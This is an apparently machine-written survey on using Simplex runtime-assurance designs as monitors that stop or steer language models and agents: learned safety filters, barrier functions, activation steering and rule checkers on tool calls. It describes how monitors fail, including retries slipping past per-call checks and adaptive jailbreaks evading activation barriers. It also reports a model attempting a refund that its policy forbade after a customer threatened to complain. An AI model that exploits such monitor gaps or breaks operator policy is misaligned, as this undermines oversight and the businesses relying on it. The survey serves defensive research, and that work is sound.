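# Simplex safety architectures as a template for monitors that intervene while a language model generates

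## How Simplex control works and where a monitor can act on a language model

The Simplex architecture is a control engineering design for safely running equipment with software that nobody can verify. A complex program, the advanced controller, operates the equipment in normal conditions. A monitor watches the equipment's state and hands control to a simpler program, the fallback, while the fallback can still keep the equipment safe. Engineers verify only the monitor and the fallback. Nobody can verify a large language model either, and developers already use monitors to stop, correct or reroute its output. The question is whether those monitors can do the job of a Simplex monitor, so that safety depends on a small trusted part and holds however the model behaves.

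### The original design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s to solve a maintenance problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield with a minor software change. The change never reached the production line because the technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process, and the line manager would not risk another attempt.

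The standard protection against computer failure was to run copies of a program on several machines and follow the majority. But copies share their design errors, and voting also hinders upgrades, since a new version has no effect until a majority of the machines run it, and by then a bug in it makes the system fail. Sha and colleagues instead let the redundant controllers differ, as long as each met the same safety requirements. An airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, since they work differently but either keeps the passengers alive.

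That arrangement lets a new, unproven controller run while an old, dependable one stands by. The group demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart keeps upright, and invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

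Sha gave the idea its general form in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in lecture slides of the same name. The principle is to separate a system's essential functions from its desirable ones, and to trust only simple software with the essential ones. Sha (2008) illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, a programmer has verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and also has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. A checker then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. The system uses the fast program's answer if it is correct and on time, and otherwise uses Bubble Sort, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

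Sorting is an easy case because a quick test can recognise a right answer. No such test exists for most commands to an aircraft. Sha's solution was to have the monitor check only whether the fallback could still stabilise the aircraft after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without establishing that it is correct. This weaker check is a large part of the appeal of Simplex for language models, where a test for a correct answer is usually unavailable too.

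A Simplex system has four main parts: an advanced controller for performance, a fallback controller for safety, a monitor with a switch that selects which of the two is in charge, and the plant, which is the thing being controlled. Engineers often call the monitor and switch together the decision module. In Sha's account of the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which have more than 25 years of service. While the normal controller is in charge, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

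The advanced controller can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without any model of what had gone wrong with the pilot. The advanced controller can also be a neural network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) treats neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and uses the switch to protect a pendulum and a small rover from their mistakes.

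### Recoverable states

A monitor that leaves the advanced controller in charge whenever the next state is safe will fail for anything with momentum. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car's present state is safe because it has hit nothing, but it will hit the wall a second later. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The larger set contains every state that currently breaks no safety constraint, and the smaller set contains the states from which the system can keep satisfying the constraints for all time. If a state belongs only to the larger set, the accident has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented.

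A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the system is still in a recoverable state, which means switching before anything has visibly gone wrong.

In simple cases, we can calculate how early the monitor must switch to the fallback. Suppose a car is travelling toward a wall at 20 m/s and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, which comes to 400/10 = 40 m. A monitor that checked continuously could wait until the wall was 40 m away. If it checks every 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m between checks, so the switching line is at 50 m and the monitor must brake as soon as it measures less than that. If it measured 49 m and did nothing, the car would be 39 m from the wall at the next check and could no longer stop in time.

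A distance of 50 m is enough only if the car holds its speed between checks, and an unverified controller might accelerate. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used a theorem prover to prove a braking example of this kind, in which the advanced controller could do anything within a limit on acceleration. If the car above can accelerate at 5 m/s² for half a second, it covers 10.6 m, reaches 22.5 m/s and then needs 50.6 m to stop, so the line moves out to a little over 61 m. Slagel and colleagues report that trying to write the proof revealed how often the monitor had to sample.

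The calculation uses the car's speed, its brakes, the checking interval and the worst acceleration available. It uses no information about how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so the design suits black boxes. But it depends heavily on the fallback. With brakes half as strong, the line for constant speed moves from 50 m to 90 m, and the advanced controller can no longer operate between those distances. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study the same trade-off in a mobile robot in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. If engineers underestimate the region from which the fallback can recover, the monitor switches too early and performance suffers. They do most of the analysis at design time, so the check on the moving robot takes only 0.028 milliseconds on average.

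Engineers can also check whether a state is recoverable by simulating the fallback forward from it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach. Its monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. It accepts a new command only if a safe continuation is attached, and it executes the stored plan if the check fails or runs out of time. The fallback controller therefore needs no advance verification, and Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs. The method requires a model of the plant accurate enough to predict where each sequence leads.

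Such a model is not always available, even in engineering. Foo notes that in chemical process control, where precise plant models are rare, engineers might have to map the recoverable region by experiment. Simplex also protects only against dangers that the sensors detect. Crenshaw points out that the pendulum system could not have kept the rod upright with a faulty sensor.

After an override, some systems return control to the advanced controller as soon as the state is safe again. Others keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, which may include a person's approval. Similarly, when a monitor interrupts a language model's answer, the system needs a way to decide whether the same model may resume.

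### How a language model produces text and actions

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the model passes all the text so far (the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it has already written) through many layers of computation. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, and the final result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

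This procedure gives a monitor many chances to intervene. Between any two tokens, the surrounding software can stop generation, substitute a different token, edit the text or pass it to another model. Each token also depends on those before it, so an answer that has begun "Sure, here are the steps" is more likely to go on to list the steps than one that has begun by asking about the purpose. A monitor that acts before the last token has to judge an incomplete answer.

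An agent is a language model inside a program that turns some of its text into actions. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to delete a folder or send an email. The program recognises the request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that an agent's plans change both the world and what the agent observes next, which makes a closed loop like that of a controller and its plant, the system it controls. A tool call is only text until the program runs it, so it can be checked first. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent for a fleet of service vehicles in which one part translates proposed actions into specific permitted tools. A gateway then checks the format and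 preconditions of these actions and tries commands in simulation before they reach real equipment.

### Where a monitor can act

The earliest point at which a monitor can act is the prompt. It reads the request, any attached documents and the earlier conversation, and acts before the model has written anything, so there is no output to undo. It can refuse the request or send it to a weaker model. However, it has to predict the answer from the question, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words.

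Once the model starts computing, a monitor can read its activations. Nesti and colleagues mention this option for neural controllers. For language models, the usual tool is an activation classifier, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the activations. It can sometimes detect what kind of answer is forming before the words appear, and the software can then stop the model or alter the activations. Only someone who runs the model has this access. The classifier also learns what a pattern means from examples, so no physical law links its output to what it measures, as one does for a speedometer.

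A monitor that acts when the model chooses its next token has access to every candidate and its probability. It can rule out a candidate or make another more likely before the token is chosen. This is the most fine-grained correction available, and it takes very little computation. But a single token is seldom harmful apart from the sentence it helps to build. A monitor that looks only one token ahead therefore makes the same mistake as a car's monitor that tests only whether the car will hit the wall before the next check.

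Buffering gives the monitor more text to check at once. The software holds back a few dozen tokens, or a sentence, and releases them after a check. This kind of streaming monitor can discard or rewrite the chunk it is checking, but it cannot recall chunks already released. If a set of instructions becomes dangerous only at its final step, the reader already has the earlier steps. A longer buffer gives the monitor more context and lets it retract more of the text, but it makes the reader wait longer.

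If the software withholds the response until it is finished, the monitor can check the whole response and discard it. If the response has already streamed to the screen, a check at the end can only delete the displayed text and prevent a follow-up, and the reader may already have copied the text.

For agents, a monitor can also act on a tool call before it runs. At that point it has access to the exact tool and inputs, and often to the contents of the account that the call would change. It can block the call, narrow it or refer it to a person. Whether the effects can be reversed after the call runs depends on the tool. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recall a sent email.

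The check on tool calls works only if the agent has no other route to its tools. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal condition of its safety guarantee. It also points to a weakness in the common practice of testing each proposal separately, which is that an agent can try again with a different proposal after a refusal. If a monitor wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of ten unsafe attempts is 40%, and for fifty attempts it is 92%. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to get around the monitor, because such systems normally retry.

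### Matching the parts

Some recent systems copy the Simplex components directly. In *GURU* (2026), a design for automating mission-critical engineering, learned agents act as the advanced controller, a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm acts as the fallback, and a rules engine acts as the monitor. Simplex fits these tasks closely because they already have trusted algorithms that can take over, which few chatbot requests have.

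Other work borrows from Simplex more loosely. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give to industrial operators, keeps the separation between an untrusted model and an independent checker but disclaims the formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change means what it should remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language-model agents an open question, arguing that these agents fail more through reasoning errors and protocol breaches than through faulty hardware or explicit logic errors.

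| Simplex component | In a vehicle | Candidate in a language model | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Complex software, a neural network or a pilot | The model, or the agent built on it | Well |
| Command | Steering, throttle, brakes | A token, chunk, response or tool call | Well for tool calls; for text the designer has to choose the unit |
| Plant | The vehicle | The computer account an agent works in; in a chat, the conversation and its reader | Doubtful for the reader, whose behaviour no equation predicts |
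| Sensor readings | Position and speed | The text so far, activations, the contents of the account | Doubtful: the reader's intentions and later actions are out of view |
| Monitor | A verified decision module | A rules engine on tool calls, or a classifier on text or activations | Fair for rules; doubtful for classifiers, which come with error rates and no proof |
| Recoverable state | A state from which the fallback can avoid a crash | A conversation or account in which the fallback can still prevent harm | Doubtful: for open-ended text it has no agreed definition |
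| Fallback | A verified baseline controller | A refusal, a weaker model, a correction, a stop or a person | Doubtful: easy to call on, but unverified |

People who work on these monitors take roughly four positions on how much the doubtful entries matter. Advocates of learned safety filters, which generalise the Simplex switch, treat generation as a system to control and train a function to estimate where the recoverable region ends. Advocates of enforced rules check an agent's actions, rather than its text, against conditions that an ordinary program can decide. Others use statistical monitors and measure how often they err, without requiring proof. Sceptics hold that the design does not carry over to language, because a conversation has no well-defined plant and no fallback that anyone has shown to be safe.

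## The case for treating generation as a system to be controlled

Advocates of learned safety filters want to apply the whole Simplex design to language models. Unlike a braking car, a web shop or a conversation has no formula for its recoverable states, so these researchers train a neural network to estimate them, and some also train the fallback.

Papers differ on what the plant is. Some treat it as the world in which an agent acts, such as a road or a shopping cart. Most treat it as the language model itself. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, does this when it describes alignment as a problem of safety enforcement. In that case, a state is a piece of text or a set of activations, and a command is a small change to it. The choice matters because a guarantee can only cover the states the designer has defined.

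### Recovery as part of the guardrail

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, treating the world as the plant, or the system to be controlled. Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues object that blocking is also an action with consequences. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its next command without replacing it can cause a crash. They also object that a classifier judges one output at a time, whereas financial or physical harm can build up over several steps that each look harmless. A guardrail therefore has to forecast where an action leads and have a recovery policy for when the forecast is bad.

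One of their test tasks shows why the forecast matters. An agent must bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds ten items worth $110, and the five most expensive cost $14, $14, $13, $12 and $12. Removing those five leaves $45, so the cart is recoverable. If the agent instead uses its first removal on a $2 item, the lowest total it can reach with the other four is $55. It is now certain to fail, although it has bought nothing and still has four removals left. A monitor that checks each click separately for danger would miss this, because removing a $2 item looks harmless on its own.

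The method begins with a failure margin ℓ, a number that is positive while the world is safe and negative once a failure has occurred. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For the cart, it is the budget minus the total. Pandya and colleagues define the margin on outcomes rather than words, so the filter never has to classify sentences by whether they sound dangerous.

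From the margin they define the safety value function:

V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t of ℓ(s_t) ]

Here z is the agent's internal summary of what it has read and done, π is a policy for choosing every later action, and s_t is the state of the world at time t. Each policy has a smallest margin, reached when the world is closest to failure, and V is the largest of these margins across all policies. In the cart example only the total at checkout counts, so V is +$5 at the start and −$5 after the wasted removal. The maximal safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. In Simplex terms, these are the recoverable states for a perfect fallback.

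The switching rule uses Q(z, a), a function closely related to V. It gives the best achievable worst-case margin if the agent takes action a now and every later action is chosen to avoid failure. If Q is positive, the filter lets the agent's action through. Otherwise, it replaces that action with the one that has the highest Q. Q therefore provides both the monitor and the fallback. The filter doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so one filter can guard several different agents.

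Nobody can compute Q exactly for an agent that works through text, so Pandya and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. They fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and treat its scores for the possible next tokens as estimates of Q. After each simulated step they move the estimate for the chosen action towards

0.01 ℓ(s′) + 0.99 min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

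where s′ and z′ are the state and the summary just after the action. The term in braces is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the best margin still achievable later. A crash that has become unavoidable thus lowers the estimate for the action that made it so, even if it comes ten steps later. The small extra weight on the immediate margin is there for a mathematical reason, since without it the repeated updates need not settle on an answer.

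Language adds two complications. An action may take many tokens to write, but the world changes only when the action is complete, so only the last token receives a new margin. The model can also choose among 128,256 tokens, and training that rewards only safety tends to produce gibberish. The usual remedy, a penalty for straying from the original model, would shift the point at which Q equals zero, which the monitor depends on. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the original model's probability. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task.

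### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. The agent reads a description of distances and angles and answers with a letter for left, straight or right. When the filter's recovery policy drove the whole course by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. Pandya and colleagues also trained a filter that received the car's exact position and heading. It succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. General-purpose models of the time did much worse when prompted to act as the filter. GPT-5, on its lowest thinking setting, succeeded in 39.5% of runs, and GPT-4o in 31.7%.

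The monitor recognised only 56% of the actions after which the filter's own fallback would fail to save the car (a true-negative rate of 0.56), and approved the other 44%. It blocked only 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe. This is the wrong balance of errors for a Simplex monitor, which can be too cautious but must hand over to the fallback while the fallback can still save the car.

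The learned value function V closely matched the value function of the filter that knew the exact position, so it identified the recoverable states well. The problem was that V describes what an ideal driver could still achieve, while the switch hands the car to the fallback that training produced, which is worse than ideal. Simplex engineers avoid this by computing the recoverable region for the specific fallback they use or, in Black-Box Simplex, by checking the plan that would run. A learned filter could in principle do the same by estimating the value of its own fallback, which would make it intervene earlier.

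Pandya and colleagues also tested a good recovery policy triggered by an ordinary detector. They trained a driving equivalent of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier for language models, by labelling each action according to whether the next state was a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that had learned to imitate the filter with exact position data. That policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but when it took over only after the short-sighted detector flagged an action, it barely improved on the unguarded agent.

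The recovery policy failed because the detector's warning came too late. The car covers 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres. A detector that looks one decision ahead gives its warning when the obstacle is at most 5 metres away, and in that distance the car can shift only about one metre sideways. The policy was good at avoiding danger but could not escape it from that close. The learned filter did better with all the agents it guarded because its monitor and fallback had trained together, and the monitor triggered the fallback while there was still room to turn. LlamaGuard without a recovery policy had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation, an option a moving car does not have.

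The shopping results are weaker evidence because the test had only eight starting conditions. The filter brought the cart under budget in seven of them, compared with five for the untrained version of the same small model and seven for GPT-4o, which had no special training. Each condition changes the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the test shows that the method can work on a web page but gives little indication of how well. The tie with GPT-4o also suggests that a capable general model may already be able to recover in familiar tasks, in which case the trained filter's advantage would be mainly in unfamiliar ones.

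In the last task, the model advised a driver instead of driving. A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the driver, and in one version it did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. When the filter intervened only when its monitor flagged danger, the cooperative driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and the contrary driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. The filter learned to write short warnings in capitals for the contrary driver. This task is the closest the experiments come to a chatbot, whose words affect the world only through a reader. However, the adviser's prompt contained the correct steering choice, which came from the filter with exact position data, so the task tested persuasion of a simulated listener more than foresight. Even so, the filter intervened at 62% of time steps with the cooperative driver and 72% with the contrary one.

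Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the trained filter, but they argue that the training problem approximates the optimal safe control solution and that statistical methods could certify the filter afterwards. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe, which many kinds of agent lack, and that each filter serves one fixed definition of safety. The simulator is the harder requirement because the filter has to lose many carts in training to learn which ones cannot be saved, and no one can run the equivalent for a reader who may or may not act on instructions for making a poison.

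### Forecasting what a model is about to write

Without a simulator of readers, the remaining option is to treat harmful text itself as the failure. The plant is then the language model, which anyone can simulate by running it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) takes this approach using reachability analysis, which starts from a set of failure states and works backwards to find every state that leads into them. Control engineers call these states the backward reachable tube.

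Here the state is the activation at one layer of the model for the latest token, and the failure set is whatever an existing classifier of offensive language scores above 0.5. Karnik and Bansal run the model on many prompts, score the growing text at each token, and train a small network to predict the worst future score from the current activation. The filter changes the activation only if the prediction is bad, in which case it tries small random changes and keeps the one with the best prediction.

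This forecast differs somewhat from the value function of Pandya and colleagues. Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which the filter cannot prevent failure, but in practice they estimate where the model goes if nobody intervenes. A bad forecast therefore indicates that the model is heading for offensive text, but not whether steering can still prevent it. That is enough for an early warning, but a Simplex switch must also account for the fallback, because the monitor can wait only as long as the fallback can still prevent failure.

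The paper proves nothing about the trained network, and its method assumes that the model always picks the likeliest next token, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness. The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of harmless ones. It therefore missed few hazards but raised many false alarms, the opposite of the driving filter's pattern. Across the models, it warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, which supports the claim that activations carry usable information about text the model has not yet written.

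Steering worked less well than detection. Among prompts that had led to offensive text, it produced inoffensive text in 54% of cases on Falcon-7B and 85% on Qwen2-1.5B, with the other models in between. The same classifier identified the original failures and judged the steered responses. These responses tended to drift from the prompt, most of all on Ministral-8B. In one example, the steered model generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal note that they have tested only offensive language and have not tested attackers who adapt to the filter.

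### Limiting how fast a score may fall

A control barrier function replaces the forecast with a speed limit. Let h(x) be a safety score that is zero or more for every safe state x and negative for every unsafe one. An engineer then allows only those commands under which h falls slowly, and ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For a system that moves in steps, such as a model adding tokens, the condition is

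h(next state) ≥ γ · h(present state), with γ between 0 and 1.

The condition allows a single step to reduce the safety score by at most a fraction 1 − γ of its current value. Repeatedly multiplying a positive score by γ never makes it negative, so a system that starts safe and always satisfies the condition stays safe. When γ is 0, the condition only forbids crossing the safety boundary, and when γ is 1, the score may never fall.

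*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies this condition to the choice of the next token. Before the model picks a token, the filter appends each likely candidate to the text, computes the score h for the result and removes the candidates that break the condition. Suppose the score is now 0.50 and γ is 0.8, so the next token must leave it at 0.40 or higher. Three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and would bring the score to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.42. The filter removes the second, although 0.30 is still on the safe side, and scales up the probabilities of the other two to 71% and 29%. If every later token lowered the score as far as the condition allows, the score would be about 0.05 after ten more tokens.

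The barrier filter is meant to interfere less than a blocklist by steering the text away from unwanted content gradually, whereas a blocklist acts only when the next token would make the text unacceptable. In the first test, Llama 3 8B continued a single sentence 100 times. A plain blocklist rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per text, and the barrier filter rejected 138 or 162, depending on its setting. The results were less consistent in a larger test in Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, which used 50 openings from Reddit posts. The filter with γ = 0, which amounts to a blocklist, rejected 368 candidates per text, while other settings of γ below 1 rejected between 299 and 575.

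Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, of all the ways to satisfy the condition, removing the offending tokens and rescaling the rest changes the model's probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The proof assumes that a permitted token exists at every step. Control barrier functions have the same requirement, since h qualifies as one only if some permitted command always exists. An engineer can establish this for a car from its braking ability, but nothing guarantees it for a score that a classifier assigns to text. Permitted tokens were hard to find at γ = 1, where the filter rejected about 10,500 candidates per text of at most 30 tokens, or some 350 for every token it wrote, and one of the resulting texts ended in invented hashtags.

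Miyaoka and Inoue took their score h from a sentiment classifier, with the goal of generating positive text. The main objection to the whole approach is that the mathematics guarantees only that h stays above zero, and h is only a classifier's estimate. They acknowledge that the classifier learned from complete texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". Their results allow a rough check, because they also had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate how positive the texts were. Its average rating was 0.24 out of 1 for the unfiltered texts and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the filtered ones at every setting below γ = 1. The filter is built to keep h positive throughout, yet GPT-5-mini rated the filtered texts only somewhat more positive. The two models do not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is a reason for caution about such a guarantee when the score stands in for something else.

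A filter that judges each token individually will also reject sentences that begin badly but end well, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Their extended version generates three tokens at a time and applies the condition to the group. It never produced non-positive text, even with only two candidate groups to compare. A method that picks the best group without a hard limit produced non-positive text 30% of the time with two candidates. *RBCBF* (2026) combines barrier control with rollback, which returns to an earlier point in the text. It treats a violation at the end as the sum of risk that built up during generation.

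Miyaoka and Inoue see a practical advantage in keeping the filter separate from the model. Operators who discover a fault in the data behind a filter can switch the filter off and keep the service running, whereas removing the influence of bad training data from the model is hard. They can also add a second filter, for example one for readability, without retraining anything. Sha's group made much the same argument for using Simplex in factories.

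### Steering activations

Scoring every candidate token with a separate classifier is slow, and choosing between tokens allows only coarse corrections. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the barrier condition to activations instead, a method they call BarrierSteer. They record a model's activations while it gives safe and unsafe answers, and train classifiers on these activations to tell the two apart. The labels apply to whole answers, so every position in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even in a harmless first sentence. This labelling is crude, but it may teach the classifiers to recognise answers that are about to become unsafe.

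The classifier's score then serves as the barrier. After each token, the software compares the current activation with the previous one and treats the difference as the model's direction of movement. If the score is too low, the software computes the smallest change to this movement that satisfies the barrier condition. When the score is already negative, the same condition pushes it back up. A designer can train separate barriers for different kinds of harm and merge them into one smooth function that is positive only if all of them are. The correction has an exact formula, so it takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. SaP, the closest earlier method, takes 140 milliseconds or more because it searches for a correction step by step.

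Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected movement satisfies the merged condition. An activation inside the safe region therefore stays there, and one outside moves back towards it at an exponential rate. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth, which their design ensures, and that the activation behaves like a point moving in a straight line over a single step. The second assumption is an approximation, because the next activation comes from running the whole model on a longer text. Tran and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds beyond one step. They also state that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended kind of safety, and that it covers activations, not the text that the user reads.

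Their experiments go well beyond sentiment. They tested four models against HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with automated attacks designed to make a model comply, and kept 80 harmful behaviours out of training for the evaluation.

| Model | Ordinary attacks that succeed, before → after | Adaptive attacks that succeed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
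| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

The ordinary attacks used the same nine methods that supplied the training data, so the near-zero rates show that the barriers work on new harmful topics, but not that they work against new kinds of attack. The adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model, was new to the barriers and succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, where results varied widely between training runs. The theorem does not rule this out, because an attacker only needs to find a harmful text whose activations the classifier scores as safe, and the filter will not intervene.

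The steering strength can be raised while the filter is in use, but this makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, thirty times the default strength cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 1.3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 70% and lowered the model's general knowledge score from 56% to 44%. At the default strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by at most four points on any model. General knowledge and school mathematics scores stayed within two points of the unfiltered models' scores, except that Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

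### Keeping a fixed distance from the boundary

The token filter had no guarantee that a permitted command always exists. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) supply one for an idealised language model, described by continuous-time equations, in which the filter can alter only the first token. They prove that any function satisfying mild assumptions is then a control barrier function, so a suitable correction exists. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* gives the result in a form closer to practice. If a designer adds a one-token prefix to every prompt, a toxicity classifier defines a barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

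An ordinary barrier lets the score come arbitrarily close to zero, where even a tiny error in the classifier or the correction can put the text on the wrong side. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed clearance ε to the same model. It uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the score h falls towards ε. One of the paper's penalties is log(h / (h − ε)). With ε at 0.1, it is 0.4 when h is 0.3 and 2.4 when h is 0.11. The filter chooses corrections that hold the penalty down, so h never reaches ε, where the penalty would be infinite. Singh and colleagues prove that h stays at or above the smaller of its starting value and a chosen target.

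The proof depends on many conditions. The classifier must be smooth and respond to changes in the last token. The first token must retain influence over the last one. This holds for almost all weights at any one state, but a user has to check it for a particular model across the region where that model operates. The proof also assumes that corrections act continuously and can be as large as necessary. The text must not start out moving too fast towards the boundary, so the guarantee doesn't cover some prompts. The equations also leave out the separate layers of real models, the rule that a token can depend only on earlier ones, and the random choice of tokens.

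Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two tokens and a single attention head. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity boundary was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for the ordinary barrier filter. The new filter's corrections were also larger, with a typical size of 24.2 compared with 0.43. In 1.3% of trials h still fell below the clearance, probably because the program updated its corrections at intervals, like the car monitor that checks only every half second, while the theorem requires continuous updates. When an adversary disturbed the corrections by up to 0.10, the score crossed the toxicity boundary in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the old one. With disturbances of up to 0.20, the figures were 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

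The fixed margin is nevertheless the most direct reply to the objection that the proof covers only a learned score. Singh and colleagues show that if the filter's classifier never differs from the true one by more than some amount η, then keeping a clearance greater than η on the filter's score keeps the text safe according to the true classifier. If the error is at most 0.05, for example, a clearance of 0.1 on the filter's score leaves at least 0.05 on the true score. They use this result to replace a non-smooth toxicity classifier with a smooth copy, and a user can compare those two classifiers. Extending the argument to harm itself would require bounding the difference between a classifier's score and the actual harmfulness of every text the model might write, including texts that an attacker has chosen because the classifier misjudges them.

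## The case for enforcing checkable rules on an agent's actions

A learned barrier's guarantee applies to a classifier's score, and it remains uncertain how closely that score tracks harm. Researchers in runtime assurance and formal methods avoid this problem by placing the monitor where an agent's text becomes an action. An ordinary program can then check, without judging what a sentence means, whether the agent has permission to use the tool, whether the amount is within budget and whether a required earlier step has happened.

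*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) bases the general case on runtime verification, the practice of checking a running system against formally stated requirements. Nobody can verify a language model's reasoning before deployment, but a monitor can still enforce safety constraints on its observable behaviour. Ferrando wants language models to help with tasks such as drafting requirements, while formal methods are still used to build the monitors and enforce their verdicts. *GURU* divides authority in the same way, stating that an AI may find a safe action but "must never decide what counts as safe".

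### A refund agent, step by step

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a checker called Agent-C and tested it on a customer service agent for an online shop. Two of the shop's policies show how it works. The agent must confirm the customer's identity before it does anything else, and a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In simplified form, the rules are:

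- Before the agent opens an order, a lookup by email must have returned the ID of the customer who owns that order.
- The agent may issue a refund only if the payment method matches the one on the order, or if its name contains "gift_card".

In one test, a customer who paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account and threatened to complain if the agent refused. When run without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, attempted the PayPal refund even though its instructions contained the policy. The table below follows a similar request through the two rules, starting with an agent that has not identified the customer.

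| Tool call that the agent proposes | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open order W5490111 | No earlier call has identified the customer | Block |
| Look up the customer by email | Neither rule restricts this tool | Allow; the shop's database returns an ID |
| Open order W5490111 | The ID matches the order's owner | Allow |
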